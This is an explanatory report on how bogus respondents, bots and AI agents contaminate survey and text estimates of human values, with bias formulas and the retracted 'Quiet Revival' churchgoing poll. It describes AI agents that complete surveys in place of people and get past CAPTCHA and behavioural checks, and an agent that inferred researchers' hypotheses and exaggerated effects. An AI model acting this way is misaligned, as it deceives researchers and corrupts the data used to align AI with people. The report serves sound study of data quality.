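# Estimating Human Values from Surveys and Text When Some Respondents Are Synthetic

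## What is being estimated, and who can contaminate the sample

Estimating human values means finding out how the members of a population divide over what is right, acceptable or worth pursuing. Social scientists have long done this by surveying samples of people. Researchers who want artificial intelligence (AI) systems to reflect the range of human values now use the same surveys, along with text from the web, as evidence of those values. Some of this evidence does not come from members of the population. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can fill in questionnaires and write posts, and some human survey-takers answer falsely to collect a reward.

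The United States file of the World Values Survey (2024), an international study of beliefs and values, holds answers from 2017 to the question of whether euthanasia is justifiable, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The 2,563 respondents who gave a number averaged about 5.4, which suggests a country sitting on the fence. Yet only a quarter of them chose 5 or 6. Some 18% answered "never", 11% answered "always", and the rest spread themselves over the other points. A sample in which 62% chose 5 and 38% chose 6 would have the same average and would describe a very different society. (These are raw counts of respondents, without the adjustments that would turn them into estimates for the whole country.)

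Other questions have no average answer, so the only sensible summary is the share of people who gave each answer. In Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2026), 21% of American adults called having an abortion morally acceptable, 47% called it morally wrong, and 31% said it was not a moral issue. A population's *value distribution* consists of the shares of its members who hold each position on a question of value. The *target population* is the people whose values a researcher wants to know.

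### Why AI researchers want the distribution

Developers commonly train chatbots on people's judgments of which answers are better, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, objected that this procedure fits a model to the average preference and so treats human variation as noise. They proposed pluralistic alignment, which aims for systems that represent differing values. One version, *distributional pluralism*, requires a model to give each answer to a question with the same probability as the reference population. They also advised researchers who compare models with groups of people to compare whole distributions of responses rather than averages, which were the usual practice but gave less clear results.

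Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate the idea with an imaginary city that may expand its car-free streets. If 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want no change, the model's answers should fall in roughly those proportions. In symbols,

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g),

where x is the question, y an answer and g the reference group, while M stands for the model and H for the humans. The right-hand side comes from observations of people, so, as Wu and Bodhwani point out, it is itself uncertain. If some of the observations are not of people in group g, a model can match the measured shares exactly and still misstate what the group thinks.

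The error can also enter twice, in training and in evaluation. Sorensen and colleagues suggest making models more distributionally pluralistic by training them on more data from the target population, including the kind of survey data that could be used to evaluate them. A model trained and evaluated on the same contaminated survey would score well despite the error.

### How people and texts enter a sample

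Researchers draw a *probability sample* by inviting people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel* describes this process for a panel of roughly 10,000 American adults. The Center mails invitations to addresses drawn at random from the Postal Service's master list of homes. In each household, the adult with the next birthday completes a survey and is then invited to join. Nobody can volunteer, and nearly every adult in the country has some chance of selection. Because the researchers know each member's probability of selection, they can count members with a low probability more heavily. They then adjust the sample to match known population totals, which helps correct for the many people who decline to take part. Counting some respondents more than others in this way is called *weighting*.

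An *opt-in panel* is made up of people who volunteer to take surveys, usually for pay. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, lists online advertising, self-enrolment and email lists as the usual ways they join. Nobody knows what chance any given adult had of ending up in such a panel. Researchers who treat it as representative therefore have to assume that, after weighting for age, education and similar traits, the volunteers think much as other people with those traits do. SSRS, a survey firm that runs a probability panel, notes that weighting can often reduce the bias from genuine volunteers, but only if they gave accurate data about themselves. The assumption sometimes holds well enough. On a broad question such as approval of the president, opt-in and probability-based polls may give similar results, according to Pew Research Center's *Do AI and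 bogus respondents threaten polling’s future?*

Open enrolment also makes cheating more profitable. Pew Research Center describes a hypothetical operator who earns $30,000 a month from five AI-run accounts, each completing 200 one-dollar surveys a day. A member of Pew's own panel who handed every survey to a chatbot would make about $22 a month, because each member has one account and receives fewer than two surveys a month. *The Fraud Problem Reshaping Survey Research* (Dutwin, 2026) likens opt-in systems to an "open bar". Pew and Dutwin's employer, the research organisation NORC, both run probability panels and so have a stake in the comparison, but the point about incentives follows from the recruitment rules alone. Members of a probability panel can still use AI, but the rules limit how many answers each of them can supply.

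*Found text*, the third source, consists of posts, comments and articles that people wrote for their own purposes. A text enters the sample when somebody publishes it and a researcher's software collects it. The unit is the document, so a person who posts every day counts hundreds of times, while a person who never posts is not counted. Researchers have no list of the population to sample from, and they often don't know the writers' ages or countries. Wu and Bodhwani observe that an online community may reflect shared norms or self-selection, so its posts are at best a sample of that community's active writers. A researcher needs other evidence to connect those posts to the values of a nation.

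### The kinds of contamination

The *contamination share*, usually written ε, is the fraction of answers or documents in a sample that do not express the view of a member of the target population. Five kinds of source can contribute to it. Some add records that belong to nobody, and others replace a real member's answer with something else.

| Kind | What supplies the content | Effect on the sample |
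|---|---|---|
| Bogus respondent | A person who is not trying to be truthful | Replaces a member's true answer, or adds an outsider |
| Scripted bot | A program that follows fixed rules | Adds a record with no person behind it |
| AI-assisted person | A real person and a language model | Replaces some of that person's answers |
| Autonomous AI respondent | A language model that operates the survey by itself | Adds a record, or replaces all of a real member's answers |
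| AI-written document | A language model | Adds a document, or replaces an author's own words |

Removing a record with no real person behind it brings the sample closer to the population. But if a real member of the population used a chatbot to answer, deleting the record removes the person along with the false answers. If such members differ from the rest, the sample will then underrepresent people like them.

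Mercer defines *bogus respondents* as survey-takers who make no effort to answer truthfully and want to finish quickly and collect rewards. Their answers contaminate the sample but aren't synthetic, because no software wrote them. The errors are also not random, since bogus respondents lean towards "yes" and tend to claim to be under 30 or Hispanic, in many cases probably falsely. These false claims matter because errors in small groups can disappear from a total. Wu and Bodhwani show this for a model's errors, and the same arithmetic applies to a survey's. If 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size favour an option, an estimate that swaps the two figures still gets the overall 50% right.

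Many bogus respondents are outside the country under study. The Association for Psychological Science's article *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a test that psychologist Leib Litman's team ran on problem accounts on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The team showed the account holders pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, and 96% of the problematic respondents gave the Indian name, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. Video interviews then confirmed that accounts that looked automated were run by people. Litman co-founded CloudResearch, which sells survey samples and fraud detection, but that commercial interest would not easily explain the results of the picture test.

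That result bears on *scripted bots* too, because researchers have often blamed them for what people did. The same article describes a 2022 paper in which Webb and Tangney judged that less than 3% of their Mechanical Turk responses came from humans. Justin Sulik replied that they had used raw data and had treated failed attention checks as proof of a bot, although people fail such checks at similar rates. Bots do get into open surveys, however. *Digital Deception*, a case study in *Ethics & Human Research*, describes a 2025 survey that recruited through social media and was meant to repeat a successful 2021 study. Bots got past its CAPTCHA tests, location limits and behavioural checks so often that the data became unusable. It is unclear whether those bots followed scripts or ran on language models.

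An *AI-assisted response* comes from a real person who took the answer wholly or partly from a language model. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers on Prolific, a large research platform, to the studies those workers had completed. They counted a submission as affected when ChatGPT's output answered a question or materially contributed to the answer. Among the 7,100 affected submissions, 55% contained AI-supplied content for something subjective or personal, such as an attitude or a preference. Workers sought this kind of help with multiple-choice and rating questions as well as essays. The help was usually brief, and in 40% of the affected submissions the worker made a single exchange with ChatGPT. A submission can therefore contain a borrowed answer to one question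 and genuine answers to most others, so ε can differ between questions in the same survey. The histories don't show what the workers finally typed into the form, and some may have ignored the advice.

*Autonomous AI respondents* complete surveys in place of a person. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, describe tools that read a study's pages, click through the consent form and complete the questionnaire, with the option of handing control back to a human when a CAPTCHA appears. The effect on the sample depends on who uses the tool. A genuine panel member who delegates a survey still occupies one place in the panel, but with a model's answers, while an operator who invents accounts adds panel members who don't exist in the population. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*,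 complain that the literature conflates such cases. They argue that an agent that completes a survey after a human gives it the link is fairly easy to build, while an agent that operates inside a managed panel must also maintain a credible identity and account history. One of these researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Their distinction is sound regardless, and showing that an agent can complete a survey from a link is weak evidence that one can operate inside a managed panel.

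The counterpart in found text is the *AI-written document*. Rilla and colleagues note that language models may already have generated or altered part of the social media data that researchers use. A program can add documents that have no human author by publishing posts itself, or alter a person's post by drafting it for them.

*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (Lin, 2026) sorts the AI cases into three pathways, which Rilla and colleagues had described under nearly the same names. *Full delegation* corresponds to the autonomous respondent and *partial mediation* to the AI-assisted person. *Spillover* has no counterpart in the table, because no software writes or edits the answer. People change what they say because they expect AI to be present in a study, or because earlier use of it has shaped their language and habits. For instance, someone might cooperate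 less in an online game because they suspect their partner is a machine. Since spillover affects genuine respondents, it would remain even if a researcher removed every synthetic response.

### Unaided views or submitted views

The size of ε depends on which view the researcher wants to measure, and data can't settle that choice. The researcher might want the *unaided view*, which is the answer a person would give with no software helping to form it at the time, or the *submitted view*, which is whatever the person is willing to put forward as their own, however they arrived at it. Suppose that of 1,000 answers to the euthanasia question, 30 come from accounts with no member of the population behind them, and 70 come from genuine members who asked a chatbot and adopted its suggestion. Then 100 answers are contaminated if the researcher wants unaided views, but only 30 are if the researcher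 wants submitted views. Every later step, from checking who is genuine to correcting the estimate, depends on this choice.

Bogus answers count as contamination under either target, since a person who clicks through for money is not expressing a view. Some uses of AI are harmless under either target. A respondent who has a chatbot translate the question and then picks a 3 has still given their own opinion. Lin's concern is consultation that shapes the response process, not just how the answer is worded. Delegation is harder to classify. A member who has an agent respond and never reads its answers has permitted the submission without adopting any view in it, and it seems right to treat those answers as contamination even under the looser target.

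Lin ends by asking when AI mediation should count as part of the "ecological baseline" of human responding, meaning the ordinary conditions in which people think and answer. According to Lin, researchers must therefore specify whether the "target cognitive system" in each study is the person alone or the person with their tools.

There is a reasonable case for including the influence of AI tools in the estimate. In Sehgal and colleagues' survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, about 63% reported using ChatGPT at least weekly. *The social consequences of AI delegation*, a preprint, argues that growing numbers of people consult AI before, alongside or instead of exercising independent judgment, though it concedes that the evidence for actual delegation is uneven. Pollsters have never disqualified respondents for discussing an issue with a spouse or reading an editorial. If people now form their opinions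 partly in conversation with chatbots, an estimate that removes that influence will describe the actual population less and less well.

We can accept part of that argument and still aim to estimate unaided views. Someone who discussed euthanasia with a chatbot last month and changed their mind now holds the new view, and will report it without help. But when someone pastes the survey question into a chatbot to save effort, the answer may never have been an opinion. Rilla and colleagues add that model-written answers tend to vary less than human ones and to follow the dominant patterns in the training data, so they hide the disagreement that a value distribution is supposed to record. Lin also warns that contaminated data may feed back into the training of future models, and a model that matched such data would partly be matching the output of earlier models. That seems a strong reason to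 prefer unaided views when estimating values to align an AI system. A pollster who only wants to predict what people will say in public could sensibly choose the other target.

Researchers who work from found text have less freedom to choose what they estimate. Survey researchers can ask people to answer without help, and can ask afterwards whether they did. Researchers using found text usually can't contact whoever wrote a post, and the post carries no reliable record of how it was written. Unless the text predates chatbots, it provides at best a submitted view.

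## How a synthetic share biases an estimate

A researcher who doesn't know which answers in a sample are contaminated can still work out how much harm they could do. Take any single answer to a question, such as "always" on the euthanasia scale. Let P be the share of genuine respondents who give that answer, and let Q be the share of the contaminated answers that match it. As before, ε is the contamination share. The share that the researcher observes is a weighted average of the two:

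observed share = (1 − ε)P + εQ

Statisticians call this Huber's contamination model, after Peter Huber, who introduced it in 1964. Kim (2026), in *An Exact Marginal Likelihood for Inference under Careless Responding*, applies it to surveys in which some people answer without reading the questions. The model makes no assumption about where Q comes from, so it covers bogus respondents, AI agents and answers borrowed from a chatbot alike. Subtracting P from both sides gives the bias, meaning the error that contamination adds to the estimate:

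bias = ε(Q − P)

The bias is the contamination share multiplied by the gap between the contaminated answers and the genuine ones. If contaminated answers were distributed exactly as genuine ones are, they would cause no bias, however many there were. Because Q and P both lie between 0 and 100%, the gap between them can't exceed 100 points, so the bias can't exceed ε. In a sample with 4% contamination, contamination can bias a share by at most 4 points. The limit also holds for combined answers such as "8, 9 or 10". Kim states it for the whole distribution, using total variation distance, which is the largest gap between two distributions over any set of answers. The limit for an average also depends on how far apart answers can be. On a scale from 1 to 10, answers can differ by up to 9, so 4% contamination can shift the average by at most 0.36.

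P describes the genuine respondents, who may differ from the target population because they volunteered or because others refused. The formula omits the resulting error.

Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, analysed more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources. They flagged people who took the survey repeatedly, reported living abroad, gave several irrelevant text answers or approved of everything. Across the study, 78% of flagged cases approved of President Trump's performance. In the sample from a crowdsourcing site, 7% of cases were flagged, and approval among the rest was 31%, according to Pew Research Center. The formula therefore gives a bias of 0.07 × (78 − 31), or about 3.3 points, compared with a recorded difference of 4 points. The small mismatch comes from rounding and from using one approval figure for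 all six sources. For an opt-in panel with 6% flagged and 40% approval among the rest, the formula gives about 2 points, which matches the recorded difference.

This agreement is not a test of the formula, which is just bookkeeping. The useful finding concerns Q. Flagged respondents liked nearly everything, and 84% of them also approved of the 2010 health care law, which Trump opposed. On questions with no obviously positive answer, Q was much closer to P. Removing the flagged cases from two of the opt-in panels left the share trusting each party on the economy unchanged. The same contamination share thus biased some questions by several points and others not at all. (Approving of everything was one of the grounds for flagging, so the definition partly built in the high approval. But even without the people who approved of everything, 80% of those who took the survey more than once approved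 of the health care law.)

Large gaps can arise on questions of value too. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Among 100 respondents from CloudResearch's Mechanical Turk service, 41% failed tests designed to detect AI agents. The average rating was 2.33 with everyone included and 1.22 without those who failed, so those who failed must have averaged about 3.9. People the researchers surveyed in person averaged 0.86. Some of the respondents who failed may have been humans who pasted in their answers, but that would not change these averages.

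### Rare views and small groups

Apart from those credited to a named source, the figures in the worked examples from here on are illustrations, chosen for easy arithmetic.

Suppose that 2% of genuine respondents think stealing is always justifiable, but 7% of all answers are contaminated, and half of those agree with the statement. Genuine respondents contribute 0.93 × 2%, or about 1.9 points, to the observed share, and contaminated answers add 0.07 × 50%, or 3.5 points. The observed share is therefore 5.4%, more than two and a half times the true figure. About two thirds of the apparent supporters are contamination, so a researcher who described their ages or politics would mostly be describing contaminated answers.

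The same contamination would barely change the estimate for a common view. If 45% of genuine respondents agreed and everything else stayed the same, the bias would be 0.07 × (50 − 45), about a third of a point. The bias is larger for rare views because almost all genuine respondents reject them, which puts their rate of agreement far below Q. False supporters can then easily outnumber the few genuine ones. Mercer likewise warns that bogus respondents can cause large errors on questions about rare attitudes and behaviours.

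In the extreme case, P is zero. When Mercer asked 11,114 opt-in respondents whether they had ever visited the International Space Station, 10% answered "yes". Almost no genuine, attentive respondent could have visited it, so εQ accounts for almost all of the 10%. Since Q can't exceed 100%, at least about 10% of the answers to that question were contaminated. This check doesn't work for questions about values, because almost any opinion has people who sincerely hold it.

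Collecting more answers from the same source does not reduce the bias ε(Q − P), because the bias does not depend on the number of answers. A larger sample reduces only sampling error, the variation due to who happens to be in the sample, which shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. In the stealing example, a sample of 100 gives a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 1% to 10%, which includes the true 2%. With 10,000 answers, the interval narrows around the biased estimate to about 4.9% to 5.8%, which excludes the true value.

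The same problem appears in Kennedy and colleagues' crowdsourced sample of 10,879 interviews. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error below one percentage point. Yet the share of respondents who said the country was heading in the right direction fell from 37% to 33% when the researchers removed the flagged cases. That four-point shift is as large as the standard error (the typical sampling error) of a random sample of about 140 people.

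An overall contamination share can also hide a much higher share in one group. Suppose that 5% of a sample is contaminated and that half of the contaminated respondents claim to belong to a group that makes up 15% of the sample. That group then contains 2.5 contaminated answers for every 15, so 17% of it is contaminated. The rest of the sample has 2.5 for every 85, or 3%. In general,

contamination share in the group = ε × (share of contaminated respondents who claim the group) ÷ (share of all respondents who claim it)

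Now suppose 30% of genuine respondents agree with a statement, both inside the group and outside it, and 70% of the contaminated answers agree. The overall estimate is 32%, only two points too high. But measured agreement is 37% in the group and 31% elsewhere, so anyone comparing the two would report a difference of more than five points, even though genuine respondents agree at the same rate in both.

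Kennedy and colleagues' data suggest that the illustration is plausible. Among their flagged respondents, 30% said they were Hispanic, compared with 10% of all respondents. Flagged cases were about 4% of the interviews across the six sources, so by the formula roughly 12% of the self-described Hispanic respondents were bogus. The pattern persisted in a 2023 Pew Research Center study described by Mercer, in which errors in opt-in surveys were on average nearly twice as large for young adults and Hispanic adults as for the whole population.

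### Lost spread and close contests

Contamination can distort the distribution of values even when the average is exactly right. In the next illustration, people are sharply divided on a question with a five-point scale. A fifth of the answers in the sample come from AI, and those cluster in the middle.

| Answer | Genuine respondents | AI answers | Observed, with 20% AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (strongly disagree) | 30% | 0% | 24% |
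| 2 | 10% | 20% | 12% |
| 3 (neutral) | 20% | 60% | 28% |
| 4 | 10% | 20% | 12% |
| 5 (strongly agree) | 30% | 0% | 24% |

The average is 3 in every column, but the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, falls from 2.6 among genuine respondents to 2.16 in the sample. Strong opinions drop from 60% of the answers to 48%, and the neutral answer goes from less common than either extreme to the most common. A researcher who compared only the survey's average with a trusted benchmark would miss these changes.

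Lin warns that even modest contamination can compress attitudinal extremes in this way. It doesn't have to, though. The variance of a mixture is

(1 − ε) × (variance of genuine answers) + ε × (variance of contaminated answers) + ε(1 − ε) × (difference between the two averages)²

The last term adds spread when the contaminated answers cluster away from the genuine average. If the AI answers in the table had all been 5, the variance would have risen to 2.72 and the public would have looked slightly more divided than it was. Bogus respondents who approve of everything could increase the spread in this way, while cautious chatbots would tend to reduce it. A sample with both might show about the right amount of spread by accident.

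A few added answers can reverse a close contest because few people separate the two sides. Suppose that option A leads option B by one point in a survey of 1,599 people, the average size of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 American presidential campaign. One per cent of 1,599 is 16, so 16 added answers for B produce a tie and the next one puts B ahead. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) calculates from the same seven polls that 10 to 52 added AI answers would flip such a poll. In general, a lead of L among n people disappears after about n × L added answers for the other side. Fewer are needed if contamination replaces genuine answers, since turning an A into a B moves the lead by two answers instead of one, so eight replacements would produce a tie in the example above.

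These examples assume one-sided contamination, which probably requires somebody who wants to change the result. If the contaminated answers were split evenly between A and B, the lead would shrink slightly but never reverse. Even without contamination, chance could easily have put the wrong option ahead, because the margin of error on the difference between two evenly matched options is almost five points in a random sample of 1,599. Contamination is a more serious danger when many surveys share it, because averaging them cancels most of the sampling error but none of the shared bias.

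### Differences and treatment effects

Much research on values concerns differences: between young and old, between countries, or between people who read one version of a question and people who read another. Let the labels 1 and 2 mark the two groups. If both have the same contamination share, the observed difference is

(1 − ε)(P₁ − P₂) + ε(Q₁ − Q₂)

In many cases the contaminated answers don't depend on the group. Someone who clicks at random, for example, clicks the same way whatever the question says. Then Q₁ equals Q₂, the second term is zero, and the true difference shrinks by the factor (1 − ε). With 10% contamination, a true gap of 20 points appears as 18. Researchers call this attenuation. It is fairly benign because the difference keeps its direction and shrinks only slightly when the contaminated share is small.

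If synthetic respondents react more strongly than people do, the second term makes the observed difference larger than the human one. Westwood gave an AI agent an established experiment that asks respondents whether they would support an American military strike on another country. Some read that the target was a democracy and others read that it was not. Among human subjects in an earlier replication, support was 41% for striking a democracy and 50% for striking a non-democracy, a difference of 9 points. The agent's figures were 23% and 57%, a difference of 34 points. If such agents made up a hypothetical 10% of a sample, the observed difference would be 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 34, or 11.5 points, so the effect would look about a quarter larger than it is among people.

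Westwood attributes the exaggeration to the agent's ability to infer what the researcher hopes to find. When asked, the agent guessed the direction of the hypothesis correctly in more than 84% of trials. A model that had learned the published result from its training data might behave in much the same way, and the formula can't distinguish the two explanations. The exaggeration was smaller in a second experiment, on attitudes to welfare, where the agent's answers favoured the hypothesis by only 3 points more than people's did. But inflation is harder to catch than attenuation, because researchers rarely look for errors in a result that confirms what they expected.

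Contamination can also create a correlation between two unrelated opinions. Kim notes that careless answers may weaken or strengthen correlations. Suppose that two unrelated views are each held by 2% of genuine respondents. As in the stealing example, 7% of the sample is contaminated, but now half of the contaminators agree with everything and the other half agree with nothing. Among genuine respondents, 2% of those who hold the first view also hold the second, but in the full sample the figure is 66%. A researcher would conclude that the two views form a single outlook, when the correlation comes from the contaminators who agree with everything.

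### Two published simulations

Sehgal and colleagues cite two simulations of how AI assistance could affect research results, and the formulas above account for both. In one, from *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026), a treatment effect falls from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations when 10% of participants use AI. Multiplying 0.40 by (1 − 0.10) gives exactly 0.36, so the simulated AI users evidently do not respond to the treatment. They must also leave the overall spread of the answers about the same, because the effect is measured in units of that spread.

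In the other simulation, Westwood and Frederick project that 4.4% assistance would inflate a result by 2.3 percentage points. Dividing 2.3 by 0.044 gives a gap between Q and P of about 52 points. If the result was a share of respondents, its true value was at most about 48%, because Q can't exceed 100%. Among the questions discussed so far, the gap was that wide only where bogus respondents approved of nearly everything, so 2.3 points looks more like a bad case than a typical one. Rothschild and colleagues question the contamination share. They argue that the reported rate of AI use is probably too high, because Westwood and Frederick gave no sign of having first applied established methods for reducing it. They also complain that outsiders can't check the figure without the questionnaire and the sampling protocol.

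Both simulations show what follows from an assumed ε and an assumed Q, so neither is evidence about actual surveys. Sehgal and colleagues found AI assistance in 1% of the Prolific submissions they observed. At that rate, the treatment effect of 0.40 would fall to about 0.396, and a gap of 52 points would produce a bias of about half a point. Sehgal and colleagues caution that the direction and size of the bias depend on the setting, and that rates from selected tasks shouldn't be applied to online research as a whole.

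### Which estimates are fragile

The effect of a given amount of contamination depends mostly on the size of the quantity being estimated. A bias of a few percentage points can be larger than a narrow lead or the share of people who hold a rare view. Estimates for small groups are fragile because contamination may be several times higher within the group than in the whole sample, and the overall rate doesn't show this. Measures of spread are also fragile because they can be biased in either direction, and the average doesn't reveal the bias.

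Contamination is much less likely to overturn a large majority. If 70% of genuine respondents hold a view and 5% of the sample is contaminated, the measured share will be between 66.5% and 71.5%, whatever the contaminated answers are. A 20-point lead would disappear only if answers added for the other side made up about a sixth of the sample. Large differences between groups are also fairly robust, as long as contamination is similar in both groups and doesn't depend on whatever separates them. Averages on broad scales are usually robust too, although they give little information about how a population divides.

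Trends need more scrutiny than they usually get, because a change in the synthetic share can look like a change in opinion. If ε and Q stay constant from year to year, a survey will slightly understate real change but get its direction right. If ε instead grows from 1% to 5% over several years, on a question where Q is 50 points higher than P, the observed share will rise by two points even if nobody changes their mind. The survey results alone would not distinguish this rise from a real shift in public opinion.

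Researchers usually can't tell from the answers alone whether a sample is contaminated. An observed share of 5.4% could come from the contaminated sample in the stealing example, or from a clean sample in which 5.4% of people hold the view. Kim points out that ε and Q are difficult to identify from the data. Without outside evidence about at least one of them, researchers can only give bounds on P, meaning a range of possible values. If about half the population holds a view and 1% of responses are synthetic, this range is negligibly narrow. But if a view appears to have 2% support, the same synthetic share means the true figure could be 2% or 1%.

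## Errors already caused by fraudulent survey-takers

Fraudulent survey-takers appear to have created the impression that churchgoing rose in Britain in the 2020s. In April 2025 the Bible Society, a charity that publishes Bibles and commissions research on religion, announced in *The Quiet Revival* that churchgoing in England and Wales was growing after decades of decline. The report relied on two online polls by YouGov, which recruits respondents from an opt-in panel and questioned 19,101 adults in 2018 and 13,146 in 2024. Lamb's *No miraculous rebirth of UK churchgoing, polling firm admits* reports that the share who said they went to church at least once a month rose from 8% to 12%, and from 4% to 16% among 18- to 24-year-olds. Christian Daily's *'Quiet Revival'* reports that the rise was steepest among young men, from 4% to 21%. Churchgoing is a behaviour rather than a value, but the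 story spread because it suggested that young people's views of religion had changed.

The Society withdrew the report on 26 March 2026, after YouGov, which ran the poll, found fraudulent respondents in the 2024 sample. YouGov looked for the contamination itself and admitted the fault, whereas outsiders usually have to infer contamination from odd results.

### Why the revival was doubtful

The British Social Attitudes survey (BSA) selects people at random from a list of postal addresses. Using its data, Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* puts the share of adults who were Christian and went to church at least monthly at 12% in 2018 and 9% in 2024. Among 18- to 34-year-olds, the share fell from 8% to 6%. YouGov's figure was below the BSA's in 2018 and above it in 2024. Differences in wording or coverage might explain the three-point gap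 in 2024 alone (the BSA includes Scotland, for example), but it was much harder to explain why YouGov's figure rose while the BSA's fell.

Some of the fall in churchgoing that the BSA has recorded since 2018 could come from a change in method. Its interviewers visited people at home until 2020, when the survey moved mainly online, and people may claim more churchgoing to an interviewer's face than on a web form. But the figures collected since the move show no revival either. NatCen, which runs the survey, reported in *No revival in sight* (2026) that weekly attendance at Christian services among people under 35 stayed between 3% and 5% in every year from 2020 to 2025. Pew Research Center also found a decline in the Labour Force Survey, a much larger government survey that also samples addresses at random. The share of 18- to 34-year-olds in that survey who called themselves Christian fell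 from 37% in early 2018 to 28% in the summer of 2025.

In January 2026, demographers at a meeting held by Humanists UK and a policy unit at King's College London suggested that junk respondents might have skewed the result, according to Humanists UK's *Bible Society retracts false Quiet Revival claims*. Humanists UK is a campaign group with an obvious interest in the outcome, but YouGov later confirmed the suggestion.

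The Tablet's *Bible Society pulls flawed 'Quiet Revival' report* (2026) reports that the Society delayed publication for three months while its researchers tried to check the data, asking about weighting, sampling error and changes in the panel. But the Society could not inspect YouGov's fraud-detection systems, and YouGov repeatedly assured it that the data were sound. David Voas, a social scientist who studies religion, told Religion News Service that the Society had refused for a year to let others study the underlying data (*UK's Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival*).

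### What went wrong in the 2024 poll

YouGov reanalysed its 2024 Bible Society survey with newer tools and found that fraudulent respondents clustered in the groups that the survey had emphasised. YouGov's *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study* reports that such respondents were more common than was typical in its other polls at the time, and attributes this to staff not applying anti-fraud measures properly. In Church Times' *Bible Society says its Quiet Revival report was based on a ‘faulty’ survey* (2026), the Society's chief executive, Paul Williams, says that YouGov "failed to activate key quality control technologies". The Society describes these as systems for excluding people who are outside the UK, take a survey twice, or answer carelessly or at random.

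The survey's design made the failure worse. YouGov had set combined quotas for age and ethnicity because it wanted a representative sample of young people from each ethnic group. Few genuine panel members fit some of those descriptions, but fraudsters like to claim that they do because they expect to receive more surveys and rewards. Hard-to-fill quotas therefore tend to let in a larger share of fraudsters. YouGov also recruited extra churchgoers to study them in detail, then weighted them back down to the level of churchgoing in the main sample. This standard procedure works only if the main sample's level is correct, and the fraud had raised that level.

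YouGov does not attribute the fraud to AI. In a Religion News Service report, the political scientist John Curtice warned that bots and AI can affect opt-in surveys, and the market researcher Chris Curtis described operators who each control many fake or semi-automated accounts, but both were talking about the polling industry in general. The fraudulent respondents in the 2024 survey may have been people, programs or both.

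Nor has YouGov published a contamination share. It says only that the fraud made "a few points difference" to the main result. The bias formula gives a rough idea of the size if we rearrange it:

ε = (observed share − P) ÷ (Q − P)

P is the share of genuine respondents who attend at least monthly, and Q is the share of fraudulent respondents who claim to. We can take P from the BSA's 2024 figures, which are 9% for all adults and 6% for young adults. (The second figure covers ages 18 to 34, so it only approximates the 18 to 24 group.) Q is unknown. A person choosing at random from the seven frequencies in the BSA's question would pick one that is at least monthly three times in seven, or 43% of the time, and a person hoping to qualify for further questions might do so more often. Half is a reasonable guess for Q, and the table shows how much the results depend on it.

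| Group and assumed P | Observed | ε if Q is 100% | ε if Q is 50% | ε if Q is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults, P = 9% | 12% | 3% | 7% | 14% |
| All adults, P = 6% | 12% | 6% | 14% | 25% |
| Ages 18 to 24, P = 6% | 16% | 11% | 23% | 42% |

If Q is 50%, about 7% of the whole sample and 23% of its 18-to-24-year-olds would have to be fraudulent. These figures are compatible, because that age group is roughly a tenth of adults and so would contain about a third of the fraudulent respondents. Kennedy and colleagues found a similar concentration among self-described Hispanic respondents.

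The second row instead starts from YouGov's 2018 figure of 8%. If YouGov's genuine respondents had followed the BSA's decline of a quarter, their true figure in 2024 would have been 6%, and the contamination share doubles. These calculations also attribute the entire discrepancy to fraud, although genuine volunteers may differ from the public too. Still, a contamination share within the range that researchers had already measured in ordinary opt-in samples could have made a decline look like a revival.

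The comparison over time was especially vulnerable because the fraud affected only one of the two surveys being compared. In Psephizo's interview *What has happened to the Quiet Revival?* (2026), Williams says there are no concerns about the 2018 survey.

Other polls seemed to confirm the revival. Pew Research Center lists several British opt-in surveys that found unusually religious young adults, including a YouGov series in which belief in God among 18- to 24-year-olds rose from 16% in mid-2021 to 45% in January 2025. Nobody has shown that fraud produced these results. But surveys that recruit from similar pools can share errors, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. Humanists UK adds that other YouGov polls from the same period found the opposite of what *The Quiet Revival* reported, as one would expect if the amount of fraud varied from survey to survey.

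### The promised rerun

YouGov promised to repeat the survey, with fieldwork by early summer 2026. The Society planned a sample of about 13,000 and probability surveys by other companies, and told Church Times it hoped to report in the autumn. Neither organisation appears to have published results by early December 2026. Even a rerun without fraudulent responses would describe 2026 and could not recover the 2024 figure. Some of YouGov's newer checks cannot be applied to old data, so the company says it cannot tell what their full effect would have been.

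The Society maintains that the revival is real and points to other evidence, such as rising Bible sales, more adult baptisms and a 2024 survey by Pew Research Center. In the Society's analysis of that survey, 50% of British Christians aged 18 to 34 attended a service at least monthly, compared with 34% of those aged 55 and over. The BSA shows a gap in the same direction, but NatCen puts it at six points on average since the pandemic and seven points before it, so the gap predates the pandemic. Young Christians may well be more committed than older ones, but a much smaller share of young people are Christian. In 2025, 25% of people under 35 called themselves Christian, and 26% of those attended monthly, which makes about 6.5% of all young adults. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52% and 20%, or about 10%.

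### Holocaust denial among young Americans

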